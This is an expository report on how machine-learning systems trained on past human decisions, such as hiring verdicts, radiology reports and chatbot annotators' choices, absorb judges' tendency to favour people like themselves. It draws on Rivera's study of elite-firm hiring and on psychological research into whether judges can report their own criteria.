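# Learning values from judges who favour people like themselves

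## Learning from past judgments, and what homophily is

Many machine-learning systems learn what people want from decisions people have already made. The training data may be an interviewer's verdicts on job applicants, a radiologist's notes on X-rays, or an annotator's choices between two chatbot answers. A system trained this way picks up whatever influenced the decisions, which can include considerations the decision-makers never mentioned and might not defend. One is resemblance to the decision-maker, because people tend to favour people like themselves. In this report, a judge is anyone whose past decisions serve as training data.

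Suppose a firm has ten years of interview records, each containing a candidate's résumé and the interviewer's verdict. The firm trains a system to predict the verdict from the résumé, and the system gives squash players higher scores than otherwise identical candidates. No interviewer ever listed squash as a requirement, and the scoring form has no box for it.

The firm is invented, but verdicts like these are easy to find. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, showed mock résumés to people who hire for elite banks, law firms and consultancies. One banker saw squash on a résumé, said "Anyone who plays squash I love", and ranked the candidate first. A hiring manager at a law firm with a "scrappy" image laughed at another candidate's lacrosse, squash and rowing and turned him down. A system trained on decisions like the banker's would raise the scores of squash players, and one trained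 on decisions like the hiring manager's would probably lower them. Both judges were looking for people who resembled them or their colleagues, and they treated squash as a sign of whether a candidate did.

A pattern like this can go unnoticed for years because nobody sees it in any single decision. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions, the algorithm revealed a gender bias that people had missed when they looked at the decisions one by one. Over 90% of US employers now rely on hiring algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), though that figure doesn't show how many of the algorithms learned from interviewers' verdicts.

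### Homophily

Homophily is sociologists' term for the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Aristotle wrote that people "love those who are like themselves", and the term goes back to a 1954 study of friendship by Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review, defines homophily as the principle that similar people have contact at a higher rate than dissimilar people do.

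That definition describes rates of contact, not people's tastes, which matters when reading a hiring record. If eight in ten applicants went to the same kind of university as the interviewer, an interviewer who chose at random would also hire about eight in ten from that kind of university. McPherson and colleagues call the similarity that results from who is available baseline homophily, and any similarity beyond that inbreeding homophily. Inbreeding homophily can be large. In a national US sample, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would have produced.

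Even the excess, which the review calls inbreeding homophily, may not come from a preference for similar people. It can also arise because people meet in clubs and workplaces whose members are already similar, or because one trait is correlated with another. If a firm's new hires all resemble its interviewers, the interviewers may be biased, or the firm may advertise in only a few places.

The narrower sense of homophily is the useful one for learning from judgments. In this sense, homophily is a judge's tendency to favour, among the candidates who actually applied, those who resemble the judge. Rivera calls a common version of this in hiring "cultural matching", where the judge picks candidates who share the judge's or the firm's leisure pursuits, experiences and style of self-presentation.

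### Criteria, stated and endorsed

A criterion is a feature of the option that changes the judge's decision when the other features stay fixed. To test whether squash is a criterion, one would show the judge two résumés that differ only in whether they mention squash and see whether the verdicts differ. Squash players might do well for another reason. For example, many of them may have attended a university the judge rates highly, in which case the university is the criterion. If the records leave out the university, a system can still use squash as a proxy for it, meaning a recorded feature that carries information about a missing one.

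A criterion is endorsed if the judge would accept it, on reflection, as a good reason for the decision. It is incidental if it affects the decision but the judge would not accept it as a reason. A criterion of either kind is unstated if the judge does not give it as a reason, whether or not the judge is aware of it.

A criterion missing from the official list is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an interviewer marks down a candidate who was rude to the receptionist. The form has no line for rudeness, and the interviewer writes only "not convinced". Asked about it later, the interviewer would probably endorse the criterion and say that of course rudeness counts. A system that removed every unstated criterion would lose this one and much of what makes an experienced judge worth copying.

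The opposite case also occurs. A consultant Rivera calls Priya worked at a firm that told its interviewers to assess "fit", roughly whether a candidate resembled the people already there. Priya thought fit should not be a consideration at all, but she used it and said so openly: "it's what [firms] want, so it's what you do". Because she rejected the criterion, it was incidental for her in the terms above, even though it was written into company policy.

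It is therefore unclear where similarity to the judge belongs, and the answer may differ from one judge to the next. Morewedge and colleagues warn that algorithms trained on hiring decisions will reflect biases that people do not endorse and may not know they have. This is surely true of some interviewers, but not all. Rivera found that the use of similarity in elite firms was often deliberate and partly official policy, and the banker who loved squash players was open about it.

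### Three ways of learning from decisions

Imitation uses examples of what a judge did in various situations to produce a rule for doing the same in new ones. Trained on the invented firm's records, it gives a verdict on each new résumé and reproduces the bonus for squash. It does not explain why the judge decided as they did.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from observed behaviour, but it produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action and is meant to represent what the judge values. To infer this function, it also needs a behavioural model (some researchers say "planner"), which is an assumption about how the judge's values, errors and biases lead to actions. A researcher who assumes that interviewers always choose what they value will conclude that they value squash, while one who assumes that interviewers are biased towards people like themselves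 can attribute the same choices to error. The observed choices alone do not settle which researcher is right.

Preference modelling trains a model on choices between options, such as pairs of candidates with a record of which one the judge picked. The model then predicts which option people will prefer, usually by scoring each one. Chatbot developers train such models on annotators' choices between answers, then use the scores to train the chatbot. A preference model used this way is called a reward model.

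### The inversion problem

A system could predict every one of a judge's decisions without having learned what the judge values. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) names this difficulty. An inversion problem arises when someone wants to know a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but has data only on behaviour and must infer the state of mind from it.

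Their main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that the owner likes. The owner also has a weakness for Doritos, which they had kept in check by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos are gone and orders more, moving from small bags to large ones, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry succeeds at predicting what the owner will eat. But its maker had promised that it would learn the owner's preferences, and it fails to do that because the owner also wanted to limit the Doritos.

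The case of the tired radiologist is closer to hiring. Developers can rarely check an X-ray against an independent physical truth, so they collect images along with what radiologists said about them, and train a system to predict what a radiologist would say about a new image. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no system for automating medical judgments that took fatigue into account, and the data typically do not include how long the radiologist had been working. The usual test of such a system does not account for fatigue either, because it compares the predictions with radiologists' statements about other images. If a tired radiologist misses a fracture and the system misses it too, the test counts the system's prediction as correct.

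This happened at a London medical school in the 1980s. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a program that a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School wrote to screen applicants. The staff member studied how the admissions staff chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. It also lowered the chances of women and of applicants from racial minorities, whatever their academic record. The application form did not mention race, so the program used surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. Matching the program to the panel's gradings had built in the panel's bias, though the close match must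 have looked like proof that the program worked. The editorial does not describe the panel's own make-up, so the case does not show that its members favoured people like themselves.

More data of the same kind would not have helped St George's. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and turning that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, a commander could not work out how far away anything was, however many echoes the instruments recorded. Interpreting human decisions requires a behavioural model in place of the physics, and psychology has few models that are precise enough. Psychologists can often say that haste makes people rely more on stereotypes, but they usually can't say how much more, which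 they would need to know to correct for it.

Their evidence from Facebook bears most directly on similarity. An audit found that the algorithm that orders users' feeds ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after controlling for how much the content interested the user. When asked, users said they valued posts by friends from their own group and from other groups about equally, though they may have given the answer that sounded decent. But the audit did not find the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on more deliberate choices, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. These results suggest that quick, automatic clicking is at least part of the cause.

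The Facebook result may not carry over to hiring, because an interviewer who has spent forty minutes with a candidate is not choosing automatically. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. An interviewer might deliberate at length and still pick the squash player. One interviewer's decisions could differ widely from their values while another's match them, and we could not tell the two interviewers apart from their verdicts.

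### A running example

The invented firm can be made simple enough to calculate with. Each candidate has a skill level, q, and a similarity, s, which is 1 if the candidate is like the judge and 0 if not. The judge compares candidates two at a time, and the probability that the judge prefers candidate A to candidate B is

σ((qA − qB) + 0.8(sA − sB)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2, and less than 50% for negative numbers. The model uses σ because judges are not perfectly consistent. The better candidate usually wins, and wins more often as the lead grows. σ also sets the unit of skill. When two candidates are equally similar to the judge, the similarity terms cancel, and the one with one more unit of skill wins 73% of the time.

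Now suppose A and B are equally skilled, but only A resembles the judge. The skill terms cancel, leaving 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so A wins 69% of the time. If B has half a unit more skill, the sum is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and A still wins 57% of the time. B needs 0.8 more units of skill than A to win half the time. This 0.8 is the similarity weight, the amount that resemblance to the judge adds to a candidate's score, measured in units of skill. The value is chosen for convenience and does not come from any study.

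When asked for reasons, the judge says that only skill counts. If that were true, two equally skilled candidates would each win half the time, whoever they resembled. Similarity is therefore an unstated criterion, but we can't tell from the formula whether it is an incidental one. On seeing the 69% figure, the judge might be dismayed and want the weight set to zero, or might say after some thought that people who work late together ought to get on, and that the weight should stay at 0.8. The record of choices would be the same either way, so a system that learned to predict those choices well would use a weight of about 0.8 in both cases.

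## How similarity enters hiring decisions

Most of the people Rivera interviewed were franker than the judge in the running example, who says that only skill counts. When she asked them to rank their criteria for job interviews, 72 of 120 put "fit" first, above analytical ability and communication, and many explained why. Others used similarity but were less comfortable about it, and they may not have noticed some of its effects.

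### Inside the firms

Between 2006 and 2008, Rivera interviewed people who hired for top investment banks, law firms and management consultancies, 40 from each industry. They included hiring partners, managing directors, human resources managers and the mid-level staff who screen résumés and meet candidates. She asked what they looked for and how they had judged people they had recently interviewed. To get them talking, she also had those who screened résumés think aloud about a set of invented ones. All the invented candidates had attended selective universities and met the firms' minimum grades, but they differed in sex, ethnicity, university prestige, grades, previous employer and extracurricular activities. Several of these changed at once from one résumé to the next, so the exercise could not isolate the effect of any one of them.

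She also spent nine months as an unpaid "recruiting intern" at one firm, which she calls Holt Halliday. She could not sit in on Holt's interviews, but she talked to interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings where they argued over candidates. She had set out to study gender, but similarity came up so often that she developed a second set of codes to track it through her transcripts and field notes.

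The firms recruited mainly on elite campuses. Candidates who passed a résumé screen met one or two employees for 20 to 45 minutes, and the successful ones came back for three to six interviews in a row. The interviewers were working bankers, lawyers and consultants who had little training in interviewing and might end up sharing an office with the people they chose. Hiring committees usually gave the interviews more weight than the résumés. A system trained on such a firm's records would mostly learn from interviewers' impressions of short conversations.

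Rivera found that similarity affected these impressions in three ways. Firms told judges to select for fit, and 117 of the 120 did so. Judges also used their own careers as a model of a good candidate (94 of 120), and they felt excited by candidates who shared their interests (107 of 120). Each figure counts the judges who, without prompting, used similarity in that way when discussing at least one candidate. The figures don't measure how far similarity could make up for a lack of skill, so nobody could calculate a similarity weight from them.

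### Fit as an official criterion

Firms required interviewers to assess fit, along with technical and communication skills, at the résumé screen and in both rounds of interviews. Rivera's judges usually took "fit" to mean what the candidate was like outside the office, whereas management researchers generally use the word for a match between a person's working habits and values and those of the organisation. The judges scored skill with clients separately, as "polish" or "presence", and believed that a firm could teach it, unlike fit.

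The judges said fit mattered because they worked more than 65 hours a week, often while travelling, and wanted colleagues whose company they would enjoy. Vivian, a law partner, wanted to know whether she could sit across a table from a new associate at 2 a.m. with a brief to finish. Many also thought the work needed little specialised knowledge beyond what the firm could teach. "A lot of this job is attitude, not aptitude", said a banker called Nicholae. To explain why fit was company policy, judges most often cited retention. Most new hires left within four years, and the firms expected people who resembled their colleagues to stay longer.

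Very little of this defence concerns performance. Judges expected similar colleagues to make long weeks more pleasant, but not necessarily more productive. A judge could therefore learn that similarity doesn't affect how well people do the job and still want to hire similar people.

At the résumé stage, judges mostly compared candidates with the firm. They described firms as having personalities, such as "fratty", "egghead", "white-shoe" or "scrappy", and looked for candidates whose hobbies matched. One invented candidate played lacrosse and squash, which lost him an interview at the scrappy law firm but made him a first choice at a white-shoe bank, where a manager thought he would get on with the traders. Paul, a lawyer who called his firm boring, usually passed over applicants with a lot of outside interests. At Holt, a manager argued against a candidate who had been articulate and had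 done well on the technical part of the interview. The manager thought the candidate, who liked 18th-century literature and avant-garde film, was too intellectual for the firm, and Holt did not invite him back.

In interviews, judges more often compared candidates with themselves. They reasoned that they represented the firm, so anyone who got on with them would get on with their colleagues. A lawyer called Carlos said, "That's all you have to go on". In Fortune (2012), Rivera explains that firms asked for intelligent people with good social skills but gave interviewers no guidelines for recognising them, "so they use themselves as a proxy".

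About four-fifths of the judges used some version of the "airplane test", which asks whether the interviewer would want to be stuck in an airport with the candidate. Human resources departments often endorsed it. A candidate could pass without resembling the interviewer, but common ground helped, and many interviewers began by scanning the résumé for a shared experience to chat about. Carlos avoided starting with law school because it was easier to find something in common when candidates talked about where they came from.

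### Where fit mattered most

Rivera found that fit mattered most in law, where new recruits spend the least time with teams and clients, and least in consulting, where they spend the most. If fit mattered because these are sociable jobs, the order should have been reversed.

| Industry | Team and client contact for new recruits | Technical part of the interview | Judges who ranked fit first |
|---|---|---|---|
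| Law | Least | None | 30 of 40 |
| Investment banking | In between | Basic finance questions | 26 of 40 |
| Consulting | Most | A business case lasting 20–30 minutes | 16 of 40 |

The ranking depends on the interview format. In a case interview, the interviewer describes an invented business problem and the candidate talks through a solution, which gives the interviewer something to assess besides the conversation. Naveen, a consultant, said that even a perfect fit would be rejected if they "absolutely bombed the case". But once a candidate had shown basic competence, fit often decided the outcome. Perry, a manager, wrote on one evaluation form that the candidate would "quickly become everyone's best friend", and sent him through to the second round although his case performance "wasn't the best".

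The comparison covers only three industries, which differ in more than their interviews. The ranking method may also exaggerate the effect of including a case in the interview. Judges ranked only the criteria they had mentioned themselves, so the case gave them one more criterion that could rank above fit. Even so, judges cared least about fit in the most sociable work, which makes it hard to argue that they cared about it because the work was sociable.

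### Merit in the judge's own image

Firms also asked interviewers to score abstract qualities such as drive, which interviewers defined from their own experience. Former college athletes tended to treat varsity sport as the best evidence of drive. Jake, a consultant and former college athlete, ranked the two athletes among the invented candidates first and second. He declined to interview the others, who had higher grades from more prestigious universities and relevant work experience. He said he knew less about what it took to edit a newspaper or run a club. Interviewers with high grades thought grades were important, while those with lower grades tended to discount them. Howard, another consultant, was impressed by a candidate's interest in his firm because her reasons for applying were the ones he would have given.

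Some of the preference for similar candidates came from better information. Jason, a banker who had attended Yale, knew that its major in ethics, politics and economics was one of the hardest there, though others might think it easy. He could therefore judge the grades of a candidate with that major more accurately than a colleague from elsewhere could. A system that learned from Jason should keep what he knew about the degree. But candidates from places no interviewer knew got no such help. Logan, an Ivy League graduate, said he couldn't tell how hard it was to do well at other universities.

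But Rivera found that similarity raised judges' opinions of a candidate's ability even apart from the information it gave them. Similarity also affected how they assessed technical skills. Bankers and consultants with degrees in finance or engineering thought those degrees were the best preparation for the job, while colleagues from other fields disagreed. Natalie, a consulting director, noticed that in case interviews, interviewers who were quick at arithmetic favoured candidates who were too, and intuitive interviewers favoured intuitive candidates.

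Earlier sociologists had described people as drifting unconsciously towards others like themselves, but judges in these firms commonly used themselves as a yardstick in a way that was "active and intentional". They had no reliable way to predict who would do well, so they looked for people who shared their own background, which they knew had led to at least some success. This isn't a foolish way to reason under uncertainty, but it relies on incomplete evidence, because everyone conducting interviews had already been hired and had stayed. An interviewer who used to row and favours other rowers has their own career as evidence, but probably hears much less about the rowers who failed or the non-rowers whom the firm never hired.

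### Excitement and the need for a champion

A shared interest could also make a judge happy. Arielle, a banker, and her best recent interviewee had both run the New York marathon, and they discovered that they both enjoyed celebrity-spotting in the city. "I loved her", Arielle said. Such feelings affected who got offers, because interviewers saw so many people that a candidate needed a champion to fight for them in the committee's discussion. Judges said they would do that only for a candidate who left them "passionate" or even "smitten", and that shared culture was one of the surest ways to make them feel that way.

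A judge could champion a candidate like himself without being typical of the firm. Vishal, a soft-spoken banker, felt out of place among colleagues who wanted preppy East Coast candidates from private schools. The only candidate he had fought for was a shy man with a strong drive to succeed, who got the job. Similarity to the judge and similarity to the firm usually favoured the same people, but this candidate was helped by his likeness to Vishal and disadvantaged by his difference from the firm's preferred type.

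Excitement about a candidate could also affect other scores. Some judges took an effortless conversation as evidence of client skills, reasoning that someone who got on well with them could get on well with anybody. Rivera also cites psychological research in which people in a good mood gave more weight to others' strengths and less to their weaknesses. A few of her judges admitted to lowering the technical bar on purpose. Max, a banking director, skipped the numerical questions when he was getting on very well with a candidate, so that he would not have to watch the candidate struggle and could report that the interview had gone well.

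Max's habit would cause trouble for anyone training a system on his bank's records, because it left no low test scores beside his favourable verdicts. An analyst could notice that mismatch in the records of a judge who gives similar candidates extra credit.

### What judges defended, admitted and missed

The judges openly defended most of what they did, including selecting on fit and using themselves as the measure of it. They also explained why they thought people with backgrounds like their own made better recruits. The form listed "fit" as a criterion but didn't define it, and in practice it could mean squash, a hometown or a taste for scuba diving. It would be premature to conclude that the judges would endorse these criteria on reflection. They had only talked to a sociologist for about an hour, and nobody had shown them figures on the downsides of their preferences or examples of candidates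 they had rejected who later did well elsewhere.

A smaller group of judges used similarity with some unease. Priya, the consultant who judged candidates on fit although she rejected it as a criterion, is the clearest case. Max seems to have known that he was protecting candidates from a test they might fail. Stephanie, who ran recruiting at a bank, said, "You are basically hiring yourself. This is not an objective process." It is unclear from her words whether she was complaining or describing the job. Several judges also noticed the habit more readily in colleagues than in themselves. Karen, a consultant, complained of the "quant guy" who wanted to reject anyone who had not studied economics or mathematics. Her own degree was in a subject she called "touchy, feely", and she counted a history degree as a plus because it might make people more creative and better with clients.

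The evidence is thinnest for the third group, criteria that judges did not see, because interviews are a poor way to study influences that people cannot report. Social class is the most likely candidate. These judges talked about the pastimes they liked as signs of personality, but those pastimes usually took years of practice and a lot of parental money, and were typical of the white upper-middle class. *The Substance of Style* (Chua and Mazmanian, 2022) describes something similar in technology companies. Evaluators there attributed an applicant's way of interacting to individual personality, while the paper draws on earlier sociology to suggest that upper-middle-class surroundings also cultivate it. If so, evaluators who sincerely wanted to avoid class bias could have rewarded class without knowing it.

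The same decision can belong in more than one of these groups. Jake defended his respect for athletes, but he might well reject a general rule that interviewers should favour candidates who share their own hobbies. Because he was an athlete himself, a system could not infer from his decisions alone whether he was acting on his respect for athletes or following that rule.

### Other explanations, and the limits of the study

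Rivera considers whether judges who seemed to favour shared culture were really favouring their own race or sex. Her best evidence against this is that most interviews paired white judges with white candidates and men with men, yet shared culture still distinguished the candidates within those pairings. Earlier research on matching by race or sex had also found positive effects, negative effects and no effect. At Holt, cultural background did not correspond closely to race or sex. Women applying from the professional school were more likely than men to be competitive athletes or former investment bankers, and members of ethnic minorities were more likely than white applicants to have been Ivy League undergraduates. Holt also hired women and minorities at higher rates than men and white applicants, though the women and minorities who applied may have been stronger candidates. Rivera does not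 suggest that the firms were free of racial or sexual bias.

Similar candidates might instead have had better résumés, but nothing on the résumé predicted interview scores or job offers at Holt. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the candidates had already passed a screen for university and usually for grades, which would weaken any link between résumés and scores or offers.

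Rivera argues that even after so much screening, judges had more than hobbies to choose on. Candidates still differed in class rank, relevant coursework, work experience, writing and test scores, and she says firms could have screened harder on any of these. Jake, for example, picked the athletes over candidates with better grades and relevant experience.

The study's limits are more serious for anyone who wants to generalise from it. It has no data on how the new hires performed, so it cannot show whether selecting for similarity served the firms well. Stein, Goldberg and Srivastava write in *Distinguishing Round from Square Pegs* that cultural compatibility can forecast productivity but is hard to measure reliably during selection. The study covers one unusually wealthy part of the labour market, where an elite degree was almost required, and the fieldwork is now almost two decades old.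 Rivera observed only one firm from within. She also says her Ivy League education may have encouraged judges to dwell on high-status pastimes. Her mixed ethnic and religious background might also have led them to speak up for diversity, but they did not.

### Later evidence

Employers value fit well beyond Wall Street. In *Guess Who Doesn't Fit in at Work?*, a set of slides for managers, Rivera reports that 82% of managers worldwide call fit one of the most important qualities in a new hire, while only a third say their company has concrete tools for measuring it. Some of these managers may mean a match in working habits, so the 82% figure doesn't show that they favour people like themselves. The shortage of tools suggests that many interviewers have little to go on but their own reactions. According to Rivera's later account in Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, interviewers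 take feeling comfortable with someone as a sign that the person suits the firm, and when they call someone a poor fit, it is often because the person's background differs from theirs.

Field experiments don't rely on what judges say. For *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) sent applications from invented law students to 316 offices of 147 law firms in 14 US cities, one to each office. The applicants had identical academic records and work experience. Half were men and half women, and half of each group listed interests that suggested a privileged background, such as sailing, polo and classical music. The rest listed track and field, pick-up soccer and country music. Higher-class men heard back from about 16% of the offices they applied to, lower-class women from 6%, higher-class women from 4% and lower-class men from 1%.

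These percentages come from small numbers. About 79 offices received each version, and only 22 in all replied with an invitation. Thirteen of those invitations went to the higher-class man, a lead too large to put down to chance, but the differences among the other three candidates could easily be chance. To find out why class had helped only men, Rivera and Tilcsik ran a survey experiment and interviewed lawyers at large firms. Lawyers thought higher-class candidates of both sexes suited their firms and clients better, but they also suspected higher-class women of being less committed to a demanding full-time career, which cancelled the advantage. A system trained only on callbacks to women would have found no benefit from sailing, because this prejudice about commitment offset the lawyers' preference for people who sail.

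The pattern is less consistent outside elite law. Thomas (2018), in *The Labor Market Value of Taste*, applied for customer service, sales, administrative and clerical jobs in four US cities. Each employer received two résumés a day apart, one listing highbrow tastes in music, sport and food and the other listing lowbrow tastes. Highbrow tastes brought women more callbacks for jobs that involved dealing with customers, but made no systematic difference for men or for other jobs. In a companion survey of 1,428 hiring managers, highbrow tastes made applicants seem more polished and more competent, though less warm, and the impression of polish best explained why managers preferred them.

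Both field experiments measured employers' preference for signs of high social class, not for applicants like themselves, since neither compared employers who shared an applicant's background with employers who did not. Law firm partners who sail may have wanted to hire other sailors, and the follow-up interviews make that plausible. Thomas's result looks less like homophily, because applicants' tastes mattered only in jobs that involved meeting the public. Employers who chose the polished applicant may have been thinking about their customers.

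The Hospitality Net article *Are you trapped by the similarity effect in your hiring decisions?*, also published on EHL Insights, a business school's site, describes a study that looked for a similarity effect and found none. Recruiters saw charts of each candidate's scores on five personality traits, and did not favour candidates whose personalities resembled their own. However, reading a chart is very different from learning in conversation that you both ran the same marathon, and Rivera cites research suggesting that perceived similarity matters more than actual similarity.

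The larger null result is harder to dismiss. The same article reports that a US team analysed more than 20,000 interviews for managerial jobs at one large organisation and found no similarity effect. These were structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a common standard. The article adds that most professional recruiters have been trained in hiring methods and in biases of perception, which the bankers and lawyers in Rivera's study mostly had not. Her own results are consistent with this, since fit counted for least in consulting, where the case took up much of the interview. Similarity could therefore have very different weights at two firms whose records of candidates and verdicts look identical, because one firm's interviewers asked a set list of questions while the other's talked about hobbies such as scuba diving.

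## What judges can report about their own criteria

Judges who are asked whether similarity affects their choices may not answer accurately. The judge in the running example says that only skill counts, but the judge's choices imply a similarity weight of 0.8. The judge may not know that resemblance has any effect, may know and prefer not to say, or may sincerely count signs of resemblance as skill, much as Jake, the consultant who had been a college athlete, counted varsity sport as evidence of drive. Tactful questioning might help with a judge who is hiding something, but it wouldn't help with one who sincerely believes the answer. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how often people don't know what influenced their choices, and the question is less settled than popular accounts of the unconscious suggest.

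### Explaining a choice after making it

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case that people are ignorant of their own criteria. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

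Another of their examples is closer to hiring. Nisbett and Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Different versions of the file varied five things, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her and then said how much each factor had affected each rating. The researchers worked out the actual effects by comparing ratings across the versions.

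For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. People who had never seen the file and guessed how each factor would affect such ratings did about as well on intelligence and as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. This gives the right answer for intelligence because everyone knows that good grades suggest it.

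If this is correct, interviewers should be most accurate about the criteria their firms teach them. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officials to be fairly accurate about how they weigh a folder, because institutions have rules for that. Rivera's firms had no comparable rules for fit. An interviewer explaining why a candidate was likeable is answering the kind of question that the readers of the file got most wrong. But each correlation for those readers covers only five factors, so the low ones are very imprecise.

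The stockings result also looks weaker now. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people usually examine a row of goods from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before, they will end up with the rightmost pair, but their real reason will be quality. Position only determines the order in which they look. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. They also cite later experiments in which people did explain their own behaviour better than observers could. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that some shoppers may have known that position affected their choice and denied it to avoid looking silly.

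The objection matters for homophily because similarity often influences judges indirectly, as position may have done. Arielle, the banker who loved a fellow marathon runner, could correctly say that she backed the candidate because their conversation went so well, yet overlook how much the marathon had contributed to that conversation. Newell and Shanks would not call that an unconscious influence on her decision, but a system trained on her verdicts would learn to favour runners whether or not the influence was unconscious.

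### Merit that changes with the candidate

People can also mistake an effect for a cause. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly, while his appearance, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version then said that these traits had made them dislike him. An interviewer who warms to a fellow rower, and then gives the rower high marks for client skills, could make the same mistake and report in good faith that the skills made them like the rower.

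Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found that evaluators changed their definition of merit to favour applicants of a particular gender. The evaluators considered a man or a woman for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Evaluators decided that the job required whichever strengths the man had, but they did not claim that he had more of those strengths than a woman with the same background. When the job was professor of women's studies, they changed the criteria in the woman's favour.

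In a further experiment, evaluators committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This is strong evidence that changing the criteria to suit the applicant helped cause the biased decisions. If the changes had been only an excuse made up afterwards, fixing the criteria in advance should have made little difference. The result also means that the timing of a question affects the answer, since an interviewer who says what the job requires after the interview may be describing the candidate instead.

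Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found much the same in six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants whose choices depended on sex or race justified them by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues argue that this makes people look unbiased to others and to themselves, so judges can do it to hide a preference or without knowing they have one. Participants sometimes favoured a group they did not belong to, and neither team measured whether candidates resembled the judge in hobbies or background. Their results make it plausible that judges describe similarity as merit, but don't show how often they do.

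Jake may be a different case again, since he seems to have respected athletes consistently, whereas the evaluators in these experiments changed their standards to suit the applicant. A series of decisions might distinguish the two habits, though a single decision could not. If an interviewer praises grades whenever the rower has better grades, and experience whenever the rower has more experience, the stated reason depends on what favours the rower. A firm that added its interviewers' written reasons to the training data, hoping to make the system select on merit, would be training it on these justifications.

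### Comparing stated weights with decisions

Policy capturing measures the gap between what judges say and what they do. A judge decides many cases with the same recorded features. A regression on the decisions then estimates how much each feature affected them when the others stayed fixed. Separately, judges state the weights they think they used, for example by dividing 100 points among the features. With enough comparisons, a regression on the running example would give a similarity weight of about 0.8, while the judge would put all 100 points on skill.

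Early results were discouraging. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study by Slovic and colleagues in which 13 stockbrokers chose stocks using eight indicators. The weights the brokers said they used correlated at only 0.34 with the weights in their decisions. Across studies of this kind, judges tended to overstate the importance of minor features and understate that of major ones.

Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, used an easier task from one of their earlier studies. They showed people several sets of weights and asked them to pick the set derived from their own decisions. People did this much better than the earlier research would have predicted, even though the weights they stated for themselves were no more accurate than usual. Harries and colleagues later repeated the test with family doctors who had made prescribing decisions about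 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months after those decisions, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. The doctor's real chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

Many people therefore know more about their criteria than they can put into numbers, although about half of the doctors still failed to recognise their own chart. Some of the apparent ignorance in older studies probably came from the method. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the comparison as two attempts to recover the judge's policy, one from statistics and the other from the judge's description. If the results don't match, either attempt could have failed. The regression draws on every decision, while the judge usually states the weights once, at the end. The choice of cases can also mislead. A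 doctor may treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warnings, because real patients often have both. If the study assigns the two at random to hypothetical patients, the regression gives each a moderate weight, and the doctor appears to lack insight for calling both very important.

The pessimists still have a good argument. In both of Reilly and Doherty's studies, the regression weights predicted new decisions better than the stated weights did for almost every judge, so the judges' descriptions left something out. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to Newell and Shanks, agree that evidence of unconscious influence depends on how well a study measures what people can report, but think Newell and Shanks's review understates that evidence. Better questioning seems to close some of the gap. When Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors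 about their policies, the stated policies predicted the judgments of 12 instructors better than the regressions did.

This research doesn't show whether people can recognise the weight they give to similarity. The researcher chooses which features go into the regression, and a file on a stock doesn't record where the broker went to school. To test for similarity, a researcher would have to record the judge's background and measure how closely each candidate matched it. In the firms Rivera studied, much of the common ground came up only in conversation, so it would be missing from the file. Recognising a weight is also different from approving of it, so a judge who picked out the right chart would still have to be asked whether they endorse the criterion.

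### Choices that annotators did not make

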